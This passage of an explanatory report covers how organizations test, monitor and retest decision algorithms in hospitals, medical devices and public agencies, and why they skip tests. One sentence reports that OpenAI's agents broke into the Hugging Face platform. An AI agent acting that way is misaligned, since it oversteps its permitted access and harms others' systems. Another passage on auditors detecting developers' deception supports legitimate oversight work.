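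A popular version called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations that would look harmless one at a time. Suppose the benefits agency completes 100 investigations of flagged claims a month and expects 60 to find nothing wrong. It tolerates up to 63, adds anything above that to a running total, subtracts anything below it, and never lets the total fall under zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes 15:

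| Month | Investigations that found nothing | Difference from 63 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 69 | +6 | 9 |
| 4 | 67 | +4 | 13 |
| 5 | 70 | +7 | 20 (alarm) |

A simpler chart that compared each month separately with the usual limit of three standard deviations would not have raised an alarm, because no month reached 75. If the true rate had risen to 68%, only about one month in 12 would reach that limit.

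A lower limit detects problems sooner but raises more false alarms. Engineers describe the trade with two averages, which *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) calls ARL₀ and ARL₁. The first is how long the chart runs before a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and the second is how long it takes to notice a real change. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models by group, measured the trade in 48 simulated runs, each with a shift introduced halfway through:

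| Alarm limit (standard deviations) | Shifts detected | Median delay, when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 periods | 59 | 10 periods |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 period | 27 | 21 periods |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 periods | 11 | 52 periods |

If each period were a month, the strictest limit would cut false alarms from more than one a year to about one every four years, but it would typically delay detection by two months and miss three more shifts. That may suit a benefits agency whose staff would soon ignore frequent alarms. For a sepsis model, two extra months of bad predictions could lead to deaths. Even the most sensitive setting missed seven shifts, so a chart with no alarms doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

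### Waiting for outcomes

Checking whether predictions are still right requires outcomes, which may take a long time to arrive. A team can check a prediction of 30-day hospital readmission after a month, but must wait two years to check one from the Colorado child-welfare model. A team that judges recent cases early will see mostly those that resolved quickly, so it should compare groups of cases at the same age, such as each month's claims six months later.

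The Michigan researchers caught the failure of the first Epic Sepsis Model by checking outcomes, but they did so in a one-off study, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the product. A routine check at any of those hospitals might have revealed the problem sooner.

Whether a check finds a problem can depend on the measure used. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* built a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017, then replayed 2018 to 2023 as if the model had been in use. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the original data, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The original figure understated the error because it came from the data used to build the model, but an error of seven beds a day still matters when planning a ward. The worst deterioration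 came between 2020 and 2022. As with the heart-surgery model EuroSCORE, a hospital monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

### How a useful model distorts its own results

When staff act on a prediction, they can prevent the outcome that would have proved it right. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 100 of the 200 would become seriously ill, as would 25 of the patients it didn't flag. Doctors treat everyone flagged, and the treatment saves 40 of the 100. The records then show only 60 true cases among the flagged patients:

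| | Without treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who become ill | 100 | 60 |
| Unflagged patients who become ill | 25 | 25 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 100 / 200 = 50% | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| Detection rate | 100 / 125 = 80% | 60 / 85 = 71% |

The more effective the treatment is, the less accurate the model's predictions appear, even though they are as good as before. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Once the model had raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured detection rate was off by about 40% of its true value, and the positive predictive value (PPV) by about 65%. Ansari et al. warn that a hospital could respond by abandoning a model that is saving patients.

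Retraining on such records could be just as harmful. The new version would learn that patients like the 40 who were saved are at low risk. It might then stop flagging similar patients, who would no longer get the treatment that kept those 40 well.

Good results after release can also be misleading if the model is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam and colleagues, describes this problem and adds that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients may be a sign that the model is helping them.

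Feng and colleagues simulated a hospital that ignores this problem and monitors only recorded outcomes. In the simulation, a model predicted readmissions, and clinicians could respond by booking a follow-up appointment. Simple monitoring was the fastest method when risk changed for all patients, but it was among the slowest in some other scenarios. A hospital can't know in advance which kind of change it will face, so it can't rely on this method.

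### Remedies and their costs

An obvious remedy, judging the model only on patients who didn't get the extra treatment, makes it look better at ruling out illness than it is. Untreated patients are mostly those the model or the doctor classed as low risk, so they tend to do well. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), an earlier paper by Feng's group, considers this remedy for a sepsis warning system whose alerts lead doctors to give antibiotics.

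Hiding the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients gives a much less biased estimate, because the choice doesn't depend on anything about the patients. But some of them will miss a treatment they needed. In the example above, measuring the detection rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 246 true cases with hidden alerts. The model would have flagged about 197 of these patients, and treatment would have saved about 79. Few hospitals could justify that once they believed the alerts worked. Ansari and colleagues also object that hiding alerts may put patients at risk once clinicians rely on them.

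Withholding help from some flagged patients to create a comparison group does much less harm if the help is only a reminder call. It can also do less harm if there are too few treatment places for everyone flagged. A lottery for the places would then create a comparison group without reducing the number of people treated, although it might pass over some of the sickest.

Randomizing doesn't always speed up detection. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, it helped when the change affected outcomes for patients with a follow-up appointment but slowed detection when the change affected those without one. Most patients had no appointment in ordinary practice, so randomizing left fewer patients without one to learn from.

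Ansari and colleagues instead correct the figures using an estimate of the treatment's effect. If a trial has shown that treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points for patients like those flagged, the hospital can add those 20 points to the recorded PPV of 30% and recover the true 50%. The correction depends on an accurate estimate. If the hospital wrongly put the effect at 10 points, it would report a PPV of 40%. The method also assumes one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

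Feng and colleagues instead favor checking whether their readmission model's predicted risks are too extreme for the patients who received each kind of care. This worked about as well without randomizing as with it. It assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which no one can verify. Ansari and colleagues also object that the method works less well the more clinicians trust the model, and that it signals a change without measuring its size.

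Tracking whether patients do better overall is no substitute for monitoring the model itself. Health may improve because of the season or a new drug, or fail to improve because staff ignore a good model.

### Groups, complaints and appeals

An overall chart can miss a failure in a small group. Suppose people in temporary housing account for 9 of the agency's 100 investigations a month, and the share of their investigations that find nothing wrong jumps from 60% to 80%. The overall share rises only to 61.8%, still below the CUSUM chart's 63% threshold. A separate chart for the group could reveal the change, but collecting 100 cases would take about 11 months.

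Separate charts for each group have the same problems as separate tests before release. Feng and colleagues note that the team needs enough data to set a starting level for each group and must correct for multiple comparisons across groups and over time. A chart is also less likely to detect a problem if the people affected only partly overlap with the group it covers.

Complaints can reveal problems that no monitoring chart tracks. Vadlamani and colleagues include users' reports among the ways to find unexpected failures, alongside audits by the organization itself, regulators and outside researchers. Appeals are even more useful to the agency because each one produces a second decision. If 12 of 15 successful appeals involve the same misread income field, the agency has found a fault that may affect hundreds of people who never appealed. It should also correct the outcomes in its records,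 or the next version of the algorithm will be trained on the overturned decisions.

Complaints can undercount harm because people may not know that an algorithm picked them out, and someone it failed to flag for help has no decision to appeal. The agency can partly make up for this by calling a random sample of people who didn't complain.

### Retesting after an update

A new threshold, a new data source or a retrained model can change who gets flagged, so the team should test again before releasing any of these changes. The test should suit the change. For a new threshold, the team can use stored scores to recalculate the results by group. For a retrained model, the team needs fresh test cases and a direct comparison with the version in use, including a list of people whose result would change.

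Even moving a model to another computer system can require testing it again. Scotland's health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission. Researchers built the fourth version in a secure facility and couldn't take the trained model out because it might have leaked patient data. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how the team retrained it elsewhere, then compared its AUROC and calibration with the original's. The model that went live was therefore not quite the one the researchers had first tested. Doctors could already see the third version's scores and may have acted on them, which complicates any test of the fourth.

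Frequent retraining isn't always worth the extra testing. In the hospital replay, the AUROC was 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three. But never retraining a model can leave it less well calibrated. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, another simulation on past records, reported an average calibration error of 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none.

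### Changes approved in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device normally has to submit it for another review before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a way around this for planned changes to AI devices. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and once the FDA has authorized both, it can make the listed changes without a new submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, shown here with an invented example for a sepsis model:

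| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes | Retrain once a year on newer patients |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests, pass marks and steps for release | Test at three new hospitals, with a detection rate of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 85% |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the tests control the risks | Newer data may improve calibration but harm small groups, so report results for each group |

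A maker can't release an update under the plan if it fails the pass marks. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance calls doing so a deviation, which would generally make the device illegal to sell and could lead to seizure or a court order. A significant change that isn't in the plan probably needs a new submission.

Regulators elsewhere are moving toward similar rules. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, limits plans to the device's original intended use and recommends a mechanism to block any change that fails. It also covers local changes, where a maker adapts the software differently for each hospital. The document isn't binding, and some countries don't accept such plans. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception for changes defined in advance, but it doesn't specify how detailed the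 definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has had an update of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for detection rate and specificity as the original, on patients who were not in its training data. The maker also had to check that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for any assessed subgroup.

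It is sensible to compare each update with both the fixed targets and the previous version. If a plan only compared each update with the previous one and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points each time, five updates could lower the detection rate by 10 points. The fixed targets prevent this, and the comparison with the previous version can catch a loss in one group that doesn't show in the overall figures.

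Most makers haven't used the scheme. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

Devices that use generative AI are harder to monitor because many run on a general-purpose model from another company. A plan that lists only the device maker's own changes wouldn't cover that company's updates to the model. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on how to regulate these devices, including after release. The law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that device makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

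## How often organizations test, and how thoroughly

Few organizations disclose whether they test their decision algorithms. The best counts come from a yearly survey of US hospitals and from the summaries the FDA publishes of each medical device it authorizes. For public agencies, the only evidence is counts of published audits and a few admissions to reporters. People misquote many of these figures, usually by treating "tested some of its models" as "never tested".

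### US hospitals

The American Hospital Association surveys every US hospital about its software. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient-record system in 2024. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on local data:

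| Models evaluated, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Some or a few | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| None (the remainder) | about 3% | about 5% | about 3% |

Adding the top two rows shows that 82% of hospitals evaluated at least some models for accuracy, 74% evaluated at least some for bias, and 79% monitored at least some after release. Very few hospitals said they had tested none of their models. But if every "don't know" answer on bias meant "none", about 26% of hospitals would have tested no models for bias.

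The respondent was usually the chief information officer. Three-quarters of hospitals made more than one person or committee accountable for evaluation, so that officer may not have heard about a test in another department.

The figures are also a poor measure of the quality of the testing. The questionnaire gave examples of what to measure, such as sensitivity or equal false positives across races, but set no minimum. A hospital that calculated one AUROC on 200 patients and a hospital that ran a six-month silent trial could both answer "all models". Nobody checked the answers, and only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the responses to match US hospitals in size, ownership, region and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct the bias if hospitals that test more were also more likely to respond.

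### Most models or any models

The most widely quoted figures are lower. A study in *Health Affairs* led by Paige Nong found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. The study came out in January 2025 but used the 2023 survey. Anyone who compares its 44% with the 74% for 2024 will conclude that bias testing shot up in a year. It didn't:

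| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Evaluated most or all for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated most or all for bias | 44% | 57% |

The *Health Affairs* figures almost certainly count hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Another analysis of the 2023 survey, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, gives 62.6% for accuracy and 45% for bias, and specifies that these cover "all or most models". The figures differ slightly, probably because the two analyses had different rules for which hospitals to include. Hospitals progressed between the two surveys mainly by testing more of their models. The share that tested any models for bias hardly changed.

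The results also depend on which hospitals are counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but also included hospitals whose models run outside the patient-record system. In this wider group, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% had tested most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all of them. Some 47% did all three, while a third did none of the three for most of their models. That third includes hospitals that tested a few models, so it doesn't measure how many never test.

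In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals monitored most or all of their AI models after release, and another 20% monitored some. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* mistakenly reports the 58.1% as the share that did any monitoring.

These are the latest testing figures, but they are already dated. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes the 2025 survey, but only for adoption. The share of hospitals with generative AI built into their record system had risen from 32% to 61% in a year. The 2024 questions about testing covered only predictive models, so they can't show whether anyone tested generative AI.

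### Where hospitals test least

Independent hospitals test much less than those that belong to a larger system. These are the shares that evaluated most or all of their models in 2024:

| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Uses the market-leading record system | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another record system | 52% | 45% | 49% |
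| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The gap grew between 2023 and 2024, as the share of hospitals testing most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive AI (37%, compared with 86% of system members), so they have little influence on the national average.

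For-profit hospitals reported the most testing, with nearly identical figures for accuracy (83%), bias (83%) and monitoring (81%). The figures may be so close because a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. If so, the survey contains fewer independent reports than the 1,587 AI-using hospitals it counts.

Hospitals were also less likely in 2023 to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Billing was then the fastest-growing use, and the share of AI-using hospitals that used AI for it rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

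Administrative models can harm patients. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined a scheduling tool that predicted who would miss an appointment, using data including ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The tool double-booked the slots of likely no-shows, so any who turned up might get less time with a doctor. The health system decided to offer these patients flexible times, video visits and help with transport instead.

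Before working on the survey, Nong interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centers. Some centers had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others one person decided what to use. Only four described considering equity in how they governed AI, Nong told Tradeoffs in *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025). The sample is small, but the result is not encouraging, because academic centers usually have more expertise than rural hospitals.

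### Medical devices

About 97% of AI medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Showing equivalence doesn't necessarily require a new study on patients. Most of these devices analyze medical images, so a doctor may base a diagnosis on their output.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, went through the public documents for all 903 AI devices listed by August 2024:

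| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 56% |
| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 24% |
| Not stated | 180 | 20% |

Even when makers reported a study, they often gave few details. The documents didn't give the study's design for 259 of the 505 devices. Of the remaining studies, 193 used past records, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomizing them, and 12 were randomized. Information on sex was available for 145 devices and on age groups for 117, but it isn't clear how often this included separate performance results.

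The newest count covers 1,357 AI medical devices authorized by December 5, 2025. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of them to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

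The title overstates the evidence. The researchers found registered trials through links on FDA summary pages, so they would have missed any trial that a maker didn't link. Windecker and colleagues had counted 53 devices with forward-looking or randomized studies in a smaller and older set, though makers may not have registered all of those studies. Even if the true number of trials were five times as high, only 170 devices, or about one in eight, would have one.

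### Results for separate groups of patients

Published results for separate demographic groups are rare. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 peer-reviewed studies that validated 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of the total) also gave the product's performance for those groups. Just eight did so for race or ethnicity. Reporting was not clearly better in newer studies, and it was no better or worse in studies paid for by the manufacturer.

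Walston and colleagues show how much an overall figure can hide. One chest X-ray product had an average detection rate of 84% in studies where women made up 47% of patients. If women also made up 47% of the true cases, and every missed case was a woman, the rate for women would be:

1 − (1 − 0.84) / 0.47 = 66%

That is the worst case, not an estimate, but a reader who knows only the 84% figure can't rule it out. For a group that makes up 14% of the cases, the worst case is zero.

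The FDA's public summaries contain even less about demographic groups. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of their summaries, 60 (9%) reported an assessment of bias and 31 (4.5%) gave the demographic makeup of the people studied. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found data on sex or race for 77 (46%) of the 168 devices authorized in 2024. That may be a real improvement, but the two studies may not have counted the same things. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products approved in Japan and found none with results by age, sex or ethnicity.

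All these studies measure what makers disclosed, which may be less than what they tested. Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that makers submit more to the FDA than it publishes, so a gap in a summary doesn't prove that nobody looked at the issue. Hospitals still can't use undisclosed results when choosing a product.

### Recalls

If testing prevents failures, untested devices should be recalled more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came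 within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

That adjustment did not account for whether the device included hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Testing also seems to help in their raw figures, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one.

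Adjusting for hardware and other differences narrowed the gap. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. The link between missing tests and recalls is therefore plausible but weak. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a maker can recall a product only after someone notices a fault.

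### Public agencies

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or roughly ten to fifteen under the strictest definitions. They found no full published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. For comparison, they cite a list of 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

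Dividing the number of audits by the 234 algorithms would not give a reliable testing rate, because the audits come from a much larger area and three of the audits examined commercial face or speech recognition services in India, not government systems. It is also unclear how many of the 234 algorithms are in use.

The total also depends on what counts as one assessment. GobLab, a laboratory at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models and published summaries. Eticas, the auditing organization that produced the count, did thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Counting each of these assessments separately would bring the total to more than twenty.

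The published record omits unpublished work, including agencies' own tests, vendors' tests and confidential audits. Eticas completed three audits of systems in Latin America, and only one became public. If that were typical, there would be about three times as many audits as have been published, which would still be very few. Eticas has an interest in showing that more audits are needed, but it is also unusually well placed to know about them.

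In the two clearest cases of an organization never having tested for bias, the city of Rotterdam, with its welfare-fraud model, and the French benefits agency CNAF both admitted this to Lighthouse Reports. The admissions are credible because agencies have little reason to invent such an embarrassing answer. But they cover only bias testing, not accuracy testing, and either agency may have run tests since. Reporters also tend to investigate systems they already suspect, so these two cases can't be used to estimate how many European agencies skip bias tests.

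### Why nobody can state an overall rate

The hospital and device figures both suggest that some testing is common but thorough testing is much less common. Hospitals check accuracy more often than bias, and more than half of AI devices have a reported clinical study, but few have published results for separate groups. Other organizations may well test less than hospitals, which have quality-assurance staff and lawyers overseeing clinical care.

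The overall rate of testing can't be calculated because there is no list of all the decision algorithms in use. The figures for hospitals and medical devices can't be applied to banks, insurers or employers, though New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. The available counts also use different units. A hospital survey may count one sepsis model hundreds of times, once for each hospital that uses it, while a device study counts each product once, however many patients it affects.

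Even for US hospitals, the share of models tested for bias is unknown. Suppose every hospital had the same number of models, "most" meant more than half, and "some or a few" meant up to half:

- At the lowest, the 57% of hospitals that tested most or all of their models tested just over half of them, and the others tested almost none. That comes to about 29% of all models.
- At the highest, that 57% tested every model, the 17% that tested some or a few tested half, and the 21% that didn't know had in fact tested everything. That comes to about 87%.

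## Why organizations skip tests or set the results aside

Organizations rarely explain why they didn't run a test, so most of the evidence comes from people who build algorithms and agreed to talk about their work. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people whose work included preventing harm from AI, at 19 organizations, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Madaio, Egede and colleagues watched 33 practitioners in teams at three technology companies plan separate tests for different groups of people for *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021). Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements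 in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025).

The three older studies recruited mostly from people who already cared about fairness, so ordinary teams probably test less than the teams in these studies. Many participants worked on chatbots, search or text prediction rather than welfare or medicine. They could describe the obstacles to testing, but nobody has measured how much more testing would happen if a particular obstacle were removed.

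### When the harm falls on someone else

A company that sells an algorithm pays for its tests, but other people may bear most of the harm from its mistakes. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and would catch a flaw that has a 10% chance of existing and would do $20 million of harm. The developer would bear 5% of that harm, through refunds and lost sales:

| | Society as a whole | Developer |
|---|---|---|
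| Harm if the flaw exists | $20,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected saving from the test (10% of the harm) | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the test | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected gain or loss | $1,800,000 gain | $100,000 loss |

If a test would prevent harm worth ten times its cost, but the developer bears less than 10% of that harm, the developer loses money by running the test and so skips it.

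Practitioners' accounts fit this explanation. Participants told Madaio and colleagues that they would choose which groups to test based partly on the likely damage to the company's image and the needs of important customers. One asked whether poor service for speakers of British English would have a "high, medium, or low" impact on public relations. Most of the organizations that Rakova and colleagues heard about acted only under outside pressure, typically from disastrous press coverage. Some staff used the threat of such coverage to win support, asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out about a problem.

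Bad publicity makes a company bear more of the harm its algorithm causes, which gives it more reason to test. But publicity does little for people whose complaints never reach a journalist.

The same account would explain why hospitals check their models for accuracy more often than for bias. An inaccurate model wastes the hospital's own money and staff time, while a biased one mostly hurts particular patients. But accuracy is also easier to measure, so the fact that hospitals check it more often is weak evidence about their motives.

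### Launch dates and competition

A test costs much more if it delays a launch. If the test in the example caused a two-month delay for a product that would earn $300,000 a month, the developer's cost would rise from $200,000 to $800,000. The developer would then have to bear 40% of the harm before testing paid off.

Practitioners in all these studies complain about deadlines. One product manager told Madaio and colleagues that "we are being asked to ship more faster", and that anything slowing this down caused tension. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Seven years later, Boufaied and colleagues still heard that fairness often came behind model performance, deadlines and missing features.

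Vadlamani and colleagues blame competition, which they argue rewards AI companies for quick releases and small gains on well-known benchmarks. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. None of the four practitioner studies compares companies facing strong competition with those facing little. Government agencies have no competitors and still rush, as the Australian case below shows. There is therefore much better evidence that deadlines crowd out testing than that competition causes the deadlines.

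### Vendors who withhold their data

A buyer may assume that the vendor has already tested the product, and the vendor may well have, but on different people. Nearly 80% of the hospitals studied in the 2023 US survey used models from their record-system vendor, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test on local data, perhaps because they trusted vendors less. They also had staff who knew how to run a test.

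Vendors often refuse to let outsiders look inside their models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that companies cite trade secrets and privacy. The paper also describes how little access outsiders got even after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

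Secrecy about an algorithm's inner workings is a weaker excuse for skipping tests when the organization already runs the algorithm. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups. They built auditing models to estimate the gap, and varied how much information each had about the classifier's inner workings, how many cases it could submit (from 4 to 100) and how much computing capacity it had. Extra cases and computing capacity improved the estimates more than information about the inner workings did.

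Real products are far larger than these classifiers, so the exact trade-off may not apply to them. But buyers can see a model's outputs, and a gap between groups appears there. The University of Michigan researchers who exposed problems with the first Epic Sepsis Model needed only its scores and their own patients' records. Access to a model's inner layers matters much more for detecting deception. When Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who substituted a false answer for the model's real one, auditors with that access had a decisive advantage.

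### Missing group labels

Many companies don't know which groups the people in their data belong to. In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, 70% of the respondents who were asked said that tools for checking fairness without individuals' demographic data would be very or extremely useful. A team working on automated hiring built such a tool, which guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use.

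One participant in the study by Madaio and colleagues doubted that the company had any approved way to collect demographic data. Several teams considered collecting it from their own colleagues instead. A participant objected that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us", who were unlikely to be the people the product served worst.

Privacy law or district policy typically bars US schools from giving companies data on individual students' demographics, but most of the other obstacles that participants described were company privacy rules, agreements with customers or a lack of experience, and managers could change some of these. Some teams had data on whole regions or organizations but quickly gave up on using it because they lacked time. A team can also ask a sample of volunteers which groups they belong to. Missing demographic data therefore justifies a small or late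 test, but it rarely justifies having no test at all, and it doesn't justify skipping a test of overall accuracy.

### Fear of creating evidence

A written test result can later prove that a company knew about a flaw. US employment law shows why this might discourage testing. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe three steps in a case about a hiring practice that looks neutral but affects groups differently:

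1. The applicant shows that the practice produces a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a real business need.
3. The applicant shows that the employer could have met that need with a less discriminatory alternative.

The third step is very hard for an applicant. Training a rival model takes money, data and expertise, and developers guard their models and data as trade secrets. Suppose the employer tests ten versions of its hiring model and finds one that is fairer and works just as well. If it keeps using the old version, the applicant could win the case with the employer's own records. An employer that never runs the comparison leaves the applicant to produce the evidence from scratch.

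Cen and colleagues want to make that easier. Their method trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the data, then estimates how fair a large model could be without losing performance. They have tried it only on synthetic data.

There is little direct evidence that companies avoid tests for fear of lawsuits, perhaps because few people would admit it. Some people declined interviews with Holstein and colleagues for fear of bad press or of revealing trade secrets. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that work on the risks of algorithms could be a "taboo topic". Both findings suggest a fear of exposure, but not specifically of lawsuits. Failing to test can also look bad in court, so legal risk could lead a company either to test or to avoid testing.

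### Nobody's job

Testing for harm can involve engineers, lawyers, product managers and the staff who will use the algorithm, and each may expect someone else to do it. One person told Rakova and colleagues that when they raised the subject, they were asked, "Whose job is this?" Eleven of the 26 interviewees volunteered to do this work outside their official roles, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. In several cases, the organization created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be released.

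Teams where no one is responsible for testing also tend to lack routines for it. Holstein and colleagues asked roughly a quarter of their respondents about their team's practices. Only 23% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had measures of fairness, and only 20% said the same about running automated tests for fairness.

An organization that appoints testers can still skip tests or set the results aside if those testers can't delay a release. OpenAI assigned experienced staff to try out each new model, but it launched one despite doubts that some of them raised.

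### Benchmarks and human reviewers

Engineers can download a benchmark and get a score the same day, but before they can test for harm, someone has to decide what harm to look for. One interviewee told Holstein and colleagues that developers had a kind of checklist for accuracy but nothing similar for fairness. Some practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed at first confused accuracy and fairness.

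Research had given practitioners limited help. According to Holstein and colleagues, researchers mostly looked for ways to correct a model without changing its training data, while practitioners more often wanted better data. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data. This mismatch helps explain why a willing team might not know how to test, but it is a less convincing reason for a large company with its own researchers.

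Other organizations rely on a person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, as the Home Office does when it defends police face searches. In the cost example, a reviewer who prevented 90% of the harm would reduce the test's value to society from $2 million to $200,000, which is what the test costs. A reviewer who prevented half the harm would leave the test worth $1 million, five times its cost.

The Colorado child-protection trial and the inspection of UK police face searches showed that reviewers' performance varies. An organization that skips a test because it expects staff to catch the errors usually hasn't measured how often they do.

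### Why a bad result may change nothing

Suppose the developer in the example runs the test and finds the flaw. Fixing it would cost $3 million, but the developer would bear only $1 million of the $20 million in harm, so it would save money by releasing the product anyway. A developer that expects to make this choice has no financial reason to run the test.

UK police made a similar choice when they went back to a lower face-search threshold, which gave them more leads to the detriment of people wrongly suggested as matches.

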